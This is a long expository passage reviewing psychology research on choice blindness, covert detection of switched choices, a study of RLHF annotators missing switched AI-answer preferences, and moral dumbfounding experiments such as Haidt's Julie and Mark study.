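Few people would call a preference between two strangers' faces a value, so the same group tried the method on things people buy and opinions they argue about. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stand in a Swedish supermarket and recruited 180 shoppers. Each shopper compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell, and the experimenters switched either the jams or the teas. They used jars with a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, and turned them over while the shopper gave her ratings. When she went back to taste her favourite jam again, she got the other one and explained why she liked it better.

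Shoppers immediately objected to 14.4% of the jam switches and 13.8% of the tea switches. Detection rose to about a third for each product when the researchers also counted people who later said they had noticed and people who only remarked that the second sample tasted or smelled different, for example stronger or sweeter. Even on this broad count, shoppers detected fewer than half of the switches between the most dissimilar pairs, which were cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, and teas smelling of mango and of Pernod, an aniseed spirit.

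Hall and colleagues argue that shoppers could tell the products apart because they said they could do so easily, with average ratings of 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. But this is another self-report, and many of those who gave it had just failed to tell the products apart. A better test would have been to give shoppers an unlabelled sample and ask which of the two products it was. The other evidence is stronger. A separate group of tasters had rated the pairs as fairly dissimilar, and shoppers noticed more switches with the least similar pairs than with the most similar ones.

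### Moral opinions

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people in a park filled in a questionnaire, rating their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Half of them rated general principles, such as that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The others rated statements on topical issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

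Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued over their opposites. When the participant folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off the page. When she turned back to it, her rating was beside the opposite statement, so someone who had wanted to forbid the surveillance now appeared to want it permitted. The experimenter asked her to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed, and summed up each position in a question ("so you do agree that…?") to prevent misunderstanding.

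Participants corrected 33.8% of the reversed principles and 48.6% of the reversed issues on the spot, usually saying they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. The totals rise to 44.4% and 50.0% when they include reversals where participants only later said they had felt something was wrong. These rates are much higher than for faces or jam, but 69% of participants still accepted at least one of their two reversed answers.

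Participants also argued for the reversed answers. Three raters read the transcripts without knowing the original answers and judged where each speaker stood. All three agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. Participants whose reversed answers were more extreme also argued for more extreme positions.

Some of the reversals weren't strict opposites. In one statement, harbouring immigrants whom the government had declared illegal was morally deplorable, and in the reversal it was commendable. Someone who thinks it is neither can consistently disagree with both versions. But this probably explains little of the result, because participants corrected all the statements at similar rates.

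### Voters before an election

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues approached voters in Malmö and Lund in the last weeks of Sweden's 2010 general election. Participants said whether they meant to vote for the left or right coalition, then marked how far they agreed with 12 policies that divided the two, such as raising the petrol tax. While each of the 113 people in the main group filled in the form, the experimenter secretly completed a second one that favoured the other coalition, then stuck it over the original answers. Another 47 people did the same interview, but their answers were left unchanged.

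The experimenter changed an average of 6.8 answers per person and asked them to explain about four of the changed answers. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed. Almost half corrected none, and only one person suspected a trick. When participants did not correct an answer, they argued for a policy they had said they opposed a few minutes earlier, and according to Hall and colleagues their arguments were often knowledgeable and coherent.

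The experimenter then added up the answers with the participant to see which coalition they favoured. For 92% of the group, the total favoured the side opposite to their original intention, and all of these people accepted it as their own. Their acceptance is not very surprising, because the total followed from individual answers they had already accepted.

Participants then marked their voting intention again. Hall and colleagues report that 48% were willing to consider changing coalitions, whereas polls had found at most 10% of voters undecided between the two. But the 48% includes the 18% of participants who were undecided at the start. Another 10% moved from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other, and 19% went from supporting one to being undecided. These are still large effects for a short conversation in which nobody argued with the participants. In the group that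 saw their own answers, voting intentions barely changed.

### People who judge AI-written answers

Developers of AI systems rely on similar judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, paid annotators compare pairs of answers written by an AI system and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If annotators' choices are poor evidence of what they value, the system may learn to produce answers that don't reflect those values.

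In *Aligning to Illusions*, a March preprint, Wu (2026) tested 50 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public dataset. After four of these comparisons, the next page showed the rejected answer under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice, and asked for a written justification. Participants objected to 9% of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

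One participant chose between two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star. She picked the one that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The other claimed that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the brightest thing in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. When Wu's program presented the second answer as her choice, she praised it as specific and accurate.

The 9% is close to the 13% for faces, but Wu used a stricter standard. An objection counted only if the participant explicitly wrote that she had not selected this answer, whereas Johansson and colleagues accepted any sign that something was wrong. Two AI systems did the coding. Nine people who never objected described the switches in a questionnaire afterwards, so 40% of the group showed some awareness of them. Many of the preferences may also have been weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's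 existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

When training a model, developers normally record the answer the annotator clicked on, and in Wu's experiment that click came before the switch. The low detection rate therefore doesn't show that the clicks were wrong. But it suggests that annotators would miss a software error that reversed their choices, and that a plausible written justification is poor evidence that the recorded choice is the right one.

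Developers might not catch such an error either. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels used to train a reward model, the model's accuracy at picking the better answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers in a small model, while in a larger model it took 33%.

Developers have other checks. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists two, comparing annotators with one another and with answers the designers labelled themselves, but notes that technical reports often explain such design choices only partly or not at all. Wu's is one small study of 50 people who had no special training and no obvious way to report a fault, and professional annotators might do better.

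### What makes people notice

The detection rates vary a good deal.

| What the experimenters switched | People | Detected at the time | Including later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 118 | 13% | 26% at most |
| Jam | 180 shoppers in all, for jam and tea | 14.4% | 20.6% |
| Tea | as above | 13.8% | 20.7% |
| Moral principles | 81 | 33.8% | 44.4% |
| Topical moral issues | 79 | 48.6% | 50.0% |
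| Policy answers | 113 | 22% | – |
| AI-written answers | 50 | 9% | – |

The jam and tea totals here leave out people who only remarked on a difference in taste or smell. Differences between rows are hard to interpret because the studies differ in procedure and in what counted as detection, so comparisons within a study are more informative.

Making the options less alike helped shoppers notice the switch but made no difference with faces. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) used pairs of photographs that an earlier group had rated as either about equally beautiful or clearly unequal, and found that the difference in ratings strongly affected detection. Their result may differ from the one for faces because their pairs varied in beauty rather than in resemblance, which is what raters had scored for the faces.

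*Strength of preference.* People who felt strongly about a moral statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but even those who had marked the very end of the scale missed 31% of the reversals. Reversing a strong opinion also moved the answer further (a 9 became a 1, while a 6 became a 4), so people may have noticed the larger change rather than the conflict with their opinion. The voter study gives some reason to doubt this, because the answers people corrected had not been moved any further than those they left alone. In the supermarket, shoppers who liked one jam much better than the other were more likely to notice the switch, but strength of preference made no difference for tea.

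General conviction is a poor predictor of whether people will notice that their answers have been switched. People who said they held strong moral opinions corrected no more answers than anyone else, and the same was true of voters who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views. Confidence in the particular choice may be a better predictor. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people who were surer of a decision were more likely to detect a switch.

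The evidence is mixed on whether people detect more switches when they have a personal stake in the choice. Politically active people were better at detecting reversals of their views on topical issues than on abstract principles. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports no effect of self-relevance. In the supermarket, shoppers who were promised their chosen tea as a gift detected 20% of the switches, compared with 46% for those who were not. The promise of a gift had no effect for jam.

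People detected more switched faces when they could look for as long as they liked, although five seconds was no better than two. Repeated switches also raise the detection rate. In an early computer version of the face experiment with five switches, the total detection rate was 32%, but it was 20% when the researchers excluded everything after each person's first detection.

People may be more likely to report a switch when they doubt the experimenter's competence. Marchant and colleagues had 77 students choose between faces on a computer, which displayed a fake error message partway through for two of three groups. An actor playing the researcher confidently fixed the fault for one group and admitted to the other that he lacked the skill. On the next switch, when students were shown the face they had rejected as if they had chosen it, 44% of those who had met the unskilled researcher pressed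 a button marked "I chose the other card", compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who saw no error. By the following switch, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Seeing the researcher fail gave students no reason to know their own taste in faces any better, but it gave them a better reason to suspect a mistake, or perhaps to mention one.

### How much an unnoticed switch proves

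If participants were sincere when they accepted the switched option, people can defend something moments after rejecting it without realising that their position has changed. An interviewer who hears Ruth explain persuasively why health comes first should conclude that she can argue well for health, but she may be able to argue equally well for her work.

People who miss the switch may still have had a preference. A participant may have found both faces attractive and liked one slightly more. Johansson and colleagues list several reasons she could then miss the switch. She might never have taken in the details of the faces, or might have forgotten her choice within two seconds. The second photograph might have overwritten her memory of the first, or she might never have compared the two. In most of these cases, her original choice could still have expressed her taste, and the problem would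 be in memory or checking. The experiment cannot distinguish between those two.

The results on moral opinions are harder to explain away than those on faces, because someone who defends surveillance after opposing it has reversed their position, not just settled for a second choice. Hall and colleagues consider whether such opinions are not real, or whether rating scales fail to capture them. They are reluctant to accept either explanation, partly because both would discredit most survey research, and suggest that people may be more open to changing their minds than they appear. People may also already have reasons on both sides. A woman who opposes surveillance may fear terrorism too. If she is told that she supports surveillance, she can talk sincerely about that fear. Every consideration she mentions may be one she really holds, and her only mistake may be about which side she thought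 was stronger.

This is compatible with the evidence that people can report how much they care about a flat's size or the traffic outside it. Those people were describing a pattern across 100 choices, and someone can know her general priorities without remembering how she made one of the choices.

Accepting a false answer also doesn't mean that the true one was unstable. The Swedish voters who saw their own answers hardly changed their voting intentions, and polls taken shortly before an election usually predict the result well. People can therefore give the same answer whenever someone asks and still abandon it when a researcher shows them a false record of what they said. The experiments measure how well an answer withstands a false record, not whether it was accurate.

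Choice blindness experiments also provide little evidence about commitments that people have lived with for years. Hall and colleagues concede in their supermarket study that no one would fail to notice if a minister switched the bride or groom at the altar. The experiment on moral principles comes closest to testing broad values. Participants did not correct most of the reversals, but they had only just read the statements and had no stake in their answers. A smoker who has spent ten years trying to quit would presumably notice if a form recorded her as indifferent to her health.

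## Do people fail to notice the switch, or notice and not say so?

Researchers who study choice blindness usually assume that a participant who doesn't object to a switch has missed it. But people often keep quiet about mistakes they have noticed. A diner who gets the wrong soup may eat it because she isn't sure what she ordered, because the waiter looks busy, or because she would be happy with either. If participants do the same, their silence is poor evidence that they don't know what they chose.

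### What silence can mean

Suppose Ruth ranks health above work in a questionnaire, and says nothing when the interviewer reads her answer back the wrong way round. She may not have noticed. She may have noticed but assumed that she ticked the wrong box, or that the interviewer knows what he is doing. She may not care much because the two were close, or she may decide on hearing the other order that it suits her better. Psychologists use the term "covert detection" for noticing a switch but not reporting it at the time. Ruth's silence gives us reason to doubt that she knew what she had answered, but only if she failed to notice the switch, and even then she may just not have been listening.

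The psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard wrote a commentary on *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), by Johansson, Hall and colleagues. They suspected that some participants sensed a mismatch but didn't want to admit it to the experimenter. They also doubted that people care much which of two strangers is more attractive. In such an artificial situation, they thought, a participant holding the wrong photograph would find it easier to come up with new reasons that turned her action into a success than to accept that it had failed. They proposed testing more important choices, such as moral ones, or giving participants independent evidence that their actions sometimes don't turn out as they intended.

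The Lund group replied that they had by then tested nearly 500 people, many of whom were "utterly surprised" to hear about the switches. They also pointed to the 84% of people who had missed every switch but said they would notice one. They thought it would be very odd for someone to notice a switch, hide it, and then say they would notice one.

This is good evidence against the idea that participants saw through the trick, but weaker evidence against the idea that they blamed themselves. A woman who thinks she pointed at the wrong photograph has noticed the mismatch, but she will still be astonished to learn that the experimenter caused it, and she can sincerely say that she would spot a trick.

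People who knowingly make up reasons might speak differently from people who give real ones. Johansson and colleagues (2006) compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of undetected switches, using word counts and a statistical analysis of word meanings, and found very few differences. They had encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute, which should have made pretence harder to keep up. Still, someone who thinks she picked the wrong card by accident can describe what is nice about the face in front of her without much pretence.

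### Asking people afterwards

Grassi and colleagues designed two experiments to find out whether participants who didn't mention a switch had noticed it. In the first, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and guessed which one in each pair had been rated higher in a photography competition. After 16 of the choices, a computer displayed a photograph for five seconds and the participants explained aloud why they had chosen it. In eight of these cases, it was the photograph they had rejected. Nobody had warned them that this might happen.

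Participants objected to 56% of the switches at once. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick, handed out a sheet with all 30 pairs in a new order, and asked which ones the computer had switched. Participants picked out 84% of the switches, including 83% of those they had let pass without comment. They wrongly picked only about 3% of the other pairs.

Ten people never objected during the experiment, but they later identified 6.7 of the eight switches on average, about as many as everyone else. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One of them exclaimed in surprise at the first two switches, then gave reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. Eight of the ten said they had given such reasons. If they remember correctly, they were not confabulating in the strict sense, because they knew they had chosen the other picture.

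People who objected to some switches and let others pass had a different explanation. Of the 13 who gave their reasons, 11 said they had thought they pressed the wrong key, and 7 had suspected a fault in the experiment. (They could give more than one reason.)

The first switch is the most revealing because participants had no reason yet to suspect one. Only 10 of the 41 objected when it happened, but 31 identified it afterwards. A researcher who counted only immediate objections would have concluded that three-quarters of the participants had missed the switch.

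The second experiment was closer to the original. Another 23 people chose the more attractive of two women's faces in black-and-white photographs, again with eight switches each.

| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41 | 23 |
| Switches | 328 | 184 |
| Reported at once | 56% | 60% |
| Identified afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Reported at once or identified afterwards | 92% | 72% |
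| Neither | 7% | 26% |
| Share of unreported switches identified afterwards | 83% | 29% |

(The researchers set aside a few unclear explanations, so the totals fall slightly short of 100%.)

The 29% for faces probably understates how many of the unreported switches participants noticed. They also failed to pick out nearly half of the switches they had objected to aloud, so the test misses many real detections when the pictures are hard to remember. If people forgot the switches they noticed silently at the same rate, and guessed about as often as they did on ordinary pairs, the figures would be consistent with their having noticed a little under half of the unreported switches. This estimate is rough, because saying something aloud probably makes it easier to remember.

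The test can also overstate how many people noticed the switch. Participants took it after learning about the trick, so some may have worked out which choices had been switched. For example, a woman might remember explaining why she chose a foggy lake, see it next to a sunny harbour on the sheet, and realise that she would have picked the harbour. She would then identify the switch even though she hadn't noticed it at the time.

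Participants' answers to an earlier question are less open to this doubt. Before revealing anything, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything special about the experiment, and 30 of the 41 who saw colour photographs mentioned the changed pictures. In the original face experiment, a similar question had revealed only one extra case. So most people in the first experiment by Grassi and colleagues had noticed that something was wrong, though after eight switches they may have been thinking mainly of the later ones. With faces, 11 of the 20 people who answered mentioned the changes unprompted. Once they knew about the trick, everyone who answered claimed to have noticed, but this may reflect how easy the claim is to make more than what they saw.

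People who were unsure of their choice were less likely to object to a switch, but their uncertainty made little or no difference to whether they identified it later. This fits the idea that they noticed the switch and didn't say so. One participant, explaining a picture she later correctly identified as switched, said it had been "a 50:50 decision". People who believed right answers would improve their chances in a raffle for €50 vouchers reported no more switches than the others, although both groups already rated themselves as highly motivated.

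### What the eyes and brain register

Pupils widen when people are aroused or surprised, so they might show that a participant noticed a switch but didn't say so. Grassi and colleagues recorded participants' pupils while each picture was on the screen, before anyone spoke. In both experiments, pupils widened more for switched pictures than for real choices, whether or not the participant later objected. From the pupils alone, the researchers could tell a switched photograph from a real choice about 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They could not tell reported switches from unreported ones.

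The pupil data don't justify Grassi and colleagues' claim that their evidence of covert detection is conclusive. The most useful comparison would be with switches that people truly missed, but the photograph experiment had only 16 usable recordings, from 11 people, of switches that participants neither reported nor identified. The pupil response to these did not clearly differ from the response to either real choices or reported switches. With faces, pupils did widen on switches that participants never reported or identified. Perhaps participants had noticed those switches and forgotten them, or perhaps pupils can react to a mismatch that the person is unaware of.

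An earlier study from Lund, *Observing and influencing preferences in real time* (Pärnamets, 2015), came to the opposite conclusion. In it, 76 people chose between faces on a computer and then indicated which facial feature had mattered most, or that they preferred the other face. They rejected 59% of the switches. When they rejected a switch, their pupils were wider, they responded faster, and they looked less at the face and more at the possible answers than when they accepted one. Pärnamets took this as evidence that people who accept a switch are not just hiding what they noticed.

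But his comparison is between averages. If participants had silently noticed a third of the switches they accepted and missed the rest, their pupils would still have been narrower on average than when they objected. A comparison of accepted switches with ordinary trials would help, but two later works describe the results of one, in a 2023 preprint by Pärnamets and colleagues, differently. According to Grassi and colleagues, pupils were wider for accepted switches than for ordinary trials, which the preprint attributed to mental effort. According to Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, there was very little difference. A small increase would fit both descriptions, and would also be expected if participants had noticed some of the switches they accepted.

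Vogel also scanned the brains of 57 people during a similar task. When they detected a switch, activity rose in several regions associated with monitoring rewards and making predictions. He found no such rise for switches they missed, which is some evidence that they hadn't noticed. But regions associated with checking memories were more active when people silently explained a choice they had not made than when they explained a real one. Vogel suggests that they were reconciling a true memory of their choice with a false belief about it. If he is right, people who accept the switch retain some trace of their original choice, though not necessarily a conscious one.

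### Asking people to look for switches

Telling people about the switches in advance removes their reasons for staying silent. Vogel had 200 people recruited online choose between faces, and they could reject a switched face by pressing a button. He warned half of them that switches would happen and asked them to catch them. Those who were warned still missed 24% of the switches, compared with 58% for those who were not.

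People who are trying to catch switches have no motive for hiding one, so the 24% are probably real failures to notice. People who weren't warned presumably watched less closely and missed at least as many. If so, they really failed to notice at least two in five of the switches they accepted (24 out of 58). Vogel's experiment doesn't show what happened with the rest, because a warning makes people look harder and also makes them more willing to object. Some of the 24% may also come from online participants who weren't paying attention at all.

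Another experiment suggests that people will readily object when they can see that something has gone wrong. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), 80 people chose between two faces, which then disappeared behind pictures of playing cards. Participants dragged a cursor to the card that hid the face they preferred. They accepted the wrong face 77% of the time when the program swapped the faces, but only 27% of the time when it forced the cursor to the wrong card and showed them the face behind it. The same people had the same button for objecting in both cases, so general shyness can't explain why they accepted the plain switches. But they may well have blamed themselves when they got the wrong face after an ordinary movement, and so kept quiet, whereas they could blame the computer when the cursor veered off.

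When the program did both things at once, the cursor veered to the wrong card, but the face behind it was the one the participant had wanted. People rejected that face 59% of the time, with high confidence. Anyone who clearly remembered her choice should have accepted it. These participants seem to have reasoned that the face must be wrong because the cursor had gone to the wrong place. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people nearly always know which face they picked and merely fail to mention the switch.

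### Reasons to doubt the experimenter

Moore and Haggard had suggested giving participants evidence that their intentions might not be carried out. Marchant and colleagues took a similar approach. They showed students the fake error message, and the researcher admitted that he couldn't fix it, after which more students objected to the next switch. In a second experiment, the task itself ran without faults, but an actor posing as a fellow participant chatted with each of 41 students in the waiting room and either praised or criticized the laboratory. Of the students who heard criticism, 25% objected to the first switch, compared with none of those who heard praise. By the third switch, the two groups were almost the same, at 15% and 14%. In a third experiment, with 442 people online, a welcome message replaced the actor, and the groups again differed only at the first switch.

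Marchant and colleagues think that a switch produces a faint sense of error, which people report only if it reaches some threshold. If distrust lowers that threshold, people should also object more often when nothing is wrong, and in the second and third experiments they did. Students who had heard the laboratory criticised rejected 2.9% of the faces they had actually chosen, compared with 0.4% for the others, and online the figures were 3.9% and 2.4%. So distrust probably made people readier to object, and not just more observant. Even so, for each switch, most of the distrustful participants did not object.

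If people notice the switch but keep quiet to please the experimenter, those who generally want to please should report fewer switches. Vogel and colleagues cite several studies that found no link between detection and scores on questionnaires measuring social desirability or compliance, while Grassi and colleagues describe such results as mixed. But these questionnaires measure general tendencies, and someone who is usually blunt may still hesitate to tell a researcher that his computer is broken.

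Pairs detect more switches than individuals, but perhaps only because two people have two chances to notice. Pärnamets compared 40 people who chose flatmates from photographs by themselves with 36 pairs who chose together. Individuals detected 20% of the switches and pairs detected 35%. If each member of a pair independently misses 80%, both will miss 64%, and the pair will detect 36%. The pairs therefore did about as well as one would expect if having a partner made nobody more willing to speak up. The comparison is rough, since one member of a pair may never have liked the face they agreed on.

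An elicitation interview, in which an interviewer guides someone back through a particular experience in detail, seems to make a larger difference. According to Marchant and colleagues, Petitmengin and colleagues found in 2013 that detection rose from 33% to 80% when participants had this kind of interview. The interview might have refreshed their memory of the choice, or given them more opportunity to voice a doubt they already had. Either way, they had kept more information about their choices than they would normally have reported.

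Vogel cites a 2022 study by Lachaud and colleagues in which people who practised meditation also detected more switches than people who didn't. This could be because practice in observing one's own mind improves introspection, but the meditators may have paid better attention to the photographs, or may have differed from the others before they took up meditation.

### Do people come to prefer what they were given?

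Someone who notices a switch and politely goes along with it should return to her original choice when she gets the chance. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested this. Forty participants chose one face from each of 15 pairs, and the experimenter used the card trick on three of the pairs. After explaining each of these choices, participants rated both faces. They then went through all 15 pairs again, without any switches, and finally rated every face on its own.

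When participants chose between the same two faces again, they repeated their original choice 93% of the time after an ordinary trial, but only 57% of the time after a switch. After switches they never detected, they repeated it 44% of the time, so they chose the face they had originally rejected more often than not. In the final ratings, they also rated rejected faces higher if the experimenter had presented them as the participant's choice (5.2 out of 10, compared with 4.6).

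These results bear on an old dispute about whether choosing something makes people like it more. In *free-choice* experiments, which go back to Jack Brehm in 1956, people rate several objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, then rate everything again. The rating of the chosen object usually goes up and that of the rejected one goes down. For decades many psychologists took this as evidence that choices change preferences.

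Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that people's ratings of two options can move apart after they choose between them, even when their preferences don't change. Suppose Ruth's real liking for a painting of a harbour is 7 out of 10, and for one of a forest it is 5. Ratings are imprecise, and the first time she happens to give both a 6. Asked to choose, she will probably take the harbour because she likes it more, so her choice is evidence of a difference that her first ratings missed. When she rates the paintings again, the best guess is that she will give them 7 and 5. The gap would then have grown from 0 to 2, although she likes each painting as much as before.

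Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate the paintings twice before choosing. The choice could not have affected those ratings, yet they moved apart as much as they did in the usual order. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman and colleagues pooled experiments designed to avoid the problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

Choice blindness experiments also avoid the problem of imprecise measurement, because the experimenter decides at random which choices to switch. Ruth's first choice measures her taste just as well on a switched trial as on an ordinary one, so imprecise measurement can't explain why people stuck with 93% of their choices on ordinary trials and 57% on switched ones. This holds only when the comparison includes every switch. The 44% for undetected switches is less informative, since people may miss a switch most often when they had little preference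 to begin with, and they would be most likely to reverse those choices anyway.

The change of preference counts against some forms of covert detection more than others. A participant who kept quiet out of politeness, or because she thought she had pointed at the wrong card, has no obvious reason to choose the other face later. But one who noticed the switch and decided she liked the other face too might well choose it later. Grassi and colleagues think many of the reported changes of preference happened this way, helped by fading memories. But Vogel found that missed switches also changed the later choices of people he had told to look for them, who would presumably have objected if they had noticed.

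Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that altering people's answers to political questions could shift their attitudes, and according to Vogel and colleagues, such changes have lasted at least a week. People seem unlikely to keep up a polite pretence for that long. However, the effect does not always appear. In their own cursor experiment, Vogel and colleagues found a significant change in preference when the cursor had veered off course, but not after a plain switch.

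### How much choice blindness survives

People who notice a switch without saying so probably account for nearly all the failures to object when colour photographs are switched, and a good part of those when faces on a screen are switched. This can't explain all the failures, because people miss switches even when looking for them and sometimes reject the face they wanted. Published rates of choice blindness that count only immediate objections as detection are best read as upper limits.

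It is less clear how far this applies to the original card experiments. Those participants had pointed at a photograph and watched the experimenter slide it towards them, so they could not easily suppose that they had pressed the wrong key. To insist on their memory, they would have had to doubt their eyes or accuse the experimenter of a trick. Grassi and colleagues accept that people's reasons for staying silent may differ between the two settings, but see no reason why people would notice less with cards. But a well-performed switch gives people good reason to trust what they see over what they remember, so some of those who accepted the wrong card may have remembered correctly and sensibly overruled their memory.

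Choice blindness also seems to be less common when people know the options well or are reporting something personal. Grassi and colleagues cite one study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the switches, and another in which people caught almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. The reversed moral opinions remain the most troubling case for anyone who asks people about their values. Some participants who stayed silent may have assumed they had misread the question, but many argued for the opposite view, which they didn't need to do to be polite.

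An experimenter could learn more by asking "Is this the one you chose?" after every choice, switched or not. Participants could then say no without having to raise the matter themselves, and a "yes" to the wrong photograph would be much better evidence than silence that they hadn't noticed the switch. Likewise, if Ruth's interviewer wants to know whether he has recorded her answer correctly, he should ask her rather than assume that she would have spoken up.

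## Can people give the real reasons for their moral judgments?

When experimenters secretly reversed people's answers to a moral questionnaire, many participants argued for views they had just rejected. Moral arguments are evidently easy to produce. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) claimed in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that people usually judge first and look for reasons when somebody asks, so those reasons can't have caused the judgment.

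### Judgment first, reasons afterwards

Haidt defines a moral intuition as a judgment that appears suddenly in a person's mind, without any awareness of having weighed evidence. Moral reasoning is conscious, takes effort and proceeds in steps. According to his *social intuitionist* model, an intuition normally causes the judgment, and the person then reasons like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth.

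The model is "social" because Haidt thinks moral reasoning mostly affects other people's judgments. If Ruth tells her sister that a neighbour was cruel to his dog, her description may trigger an intuition in her sister. Her sister may also come to agree just because Ruth thinks so. Haidt accepts that people sometimes change their own minds by reasoning in private, or by imagining themselves in someone else's position, but he thinks this is rare. He describes how people judge without recommending it, and notes that following moral intuitions can have disastrous results in public policy.

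He offered the model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact. Much of his evidence, including Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, comes from outside morality. He also relied on research showing that people look for arguments that support the side they already favour. But *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, points out that most of this research is about people's judgments of themselves, such as how clever or healthy they are. Moral judgments are often about strangers, so people have less to gain from a particular answer.

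In a 1993 study, Haidt, Koller and Dias asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said that nobody was hurt, but they usually still called the acts wrong. How much an act would bother them predicted their verdict better than whether they thought it harmful. This correlation can't show whether the discomfort or the verdict came first. Haidt makes the same objection to his opponents' evidence. People who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, but that belief may be either a cause or a result of their opposition.

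### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence for Haidt's view comes from interviews about a story. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. Haidt reports that most people immediately call this wrong and then search for a reason. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They say the siblings will suffer emotionally, although in the story they don't. Eventually many say that they can't explain it but just know it is wrong. Haidt and his colleagues call it *moral dumbfounding* when someone is puzzled to find no reasons for a judgment but stubbornly keeps it.

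In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. Besides the incest story, the students heard one about a woman who eats a piece of a corpse donated to the laboratory where she works. They also had to decide whether to drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach, and whether to sell their soul to the experimenter for two dollars in a contract marked as not binding. For comparison, they discussed whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, a dilemma with obvious reasons on both sides. The interviewer argued against whatever position the student took.

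At first, 20% said that what Julie and Mark did was OK. By the end, 32% did, so about two-thirds still condemned it. In the interviews about incest, 23 students said they couldn't explain their judgment, compared with two in the interviews about Heinz. The comparison is useful because an interviewer who contradicts everything might fluster people on any subject. In a 2005 interview with The Believer, Haidt said that some participants were puzzled by their lack of reasons, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and said with full poise that it was just wrong.

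The original study of moral dumbfounding was influential, but the team published it as a university report without peer review. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) noted that nobody had directly replicated the study or defined a specific measure of dumbfounding.

### Did participants believe the story?

A student who says "they'll be hurt" has given a good reason if she thinks it's true. The interviewer can reply that the story rules out harm, but the student may not believe the story. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable they found the story's assurances, from 0 to 100. The students believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but doubted that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for anyone (20).

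Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 condemned the act. The students chose reasons from a list and could add their own. The interviewer told most of those who objected that it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur", and none of them changed their verdict. But 17 withdrew at least one reason, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Most showed Haidt's signs of being dumbfounded. Yet even then, none of the 21 believed that the act would have no bad consequences.

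Some of the students withdrew reasons that the interviewer's argument didn't refute, such as that the act *could* have caused harm. Driving drunk is wrong for that reason, even if the driver gets home without hitting anyone. When Royzman and colleagues pointed out the inconsistency, most of the students said they had felt pressure to withdraw their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if the story were true. In this they resemble people who notice that a photograph has been switched but don't say so.

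In a third study, of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues counted people as lacking reasons only if they believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when someone gets hurt. Fourteen students met both conditions, and four of those had condemned the siblings. When interviewed, one of the four changed her verdict, one gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable, and one said he had only meant to report what society thinks. That left one dumbfounded person out of 53. Disbelief that the relationship would survive strongly predicted condemnation. Disgust at the story did not predict condemnation once the researchers controlled for that disbelief.

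### Having a reason and using it

A later paper, *Reasons or rationalizations*, replies that people who tick a reason on a list have not shown that it guided their judgment. A student who has never thought about whether breaking norms is inherently wrong might agree with the idea when she reads it because it fits a verdict she has already reached. McHugh and colleagues also point out in the paper that four dumbfounded people in 53 is significantly more than none. The number fell to one only after interviewers confronted the four with their inconsistencies, which is also a form of social pressure.

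They therefore excluded people from the count only if they had written a reason in their own words and endorsed it afterwards. In a second study, they also checked whether people applied their harm-based reasons consistently in other contexts, and few did. Dumbfounding reappeared in both studies. *Just wrong?* reports dumbfounding in Chinese and Indian samples and in a mixed sample mainly from the Middle East and North Africa.

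The share of people found to have no reasons for their moral judgment depends heavily on the measure. In two of the studies from 2017, 20% and 16% of participants admitted to having no reasons. Counting people who wrote only something like "it's just wrong" raises the figures to 32% and 24%. Royzman and colleagues would object to counting them, because people who made such declarations were more likely to hold that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself, and "it's just wrong" may be a short way of saying so.

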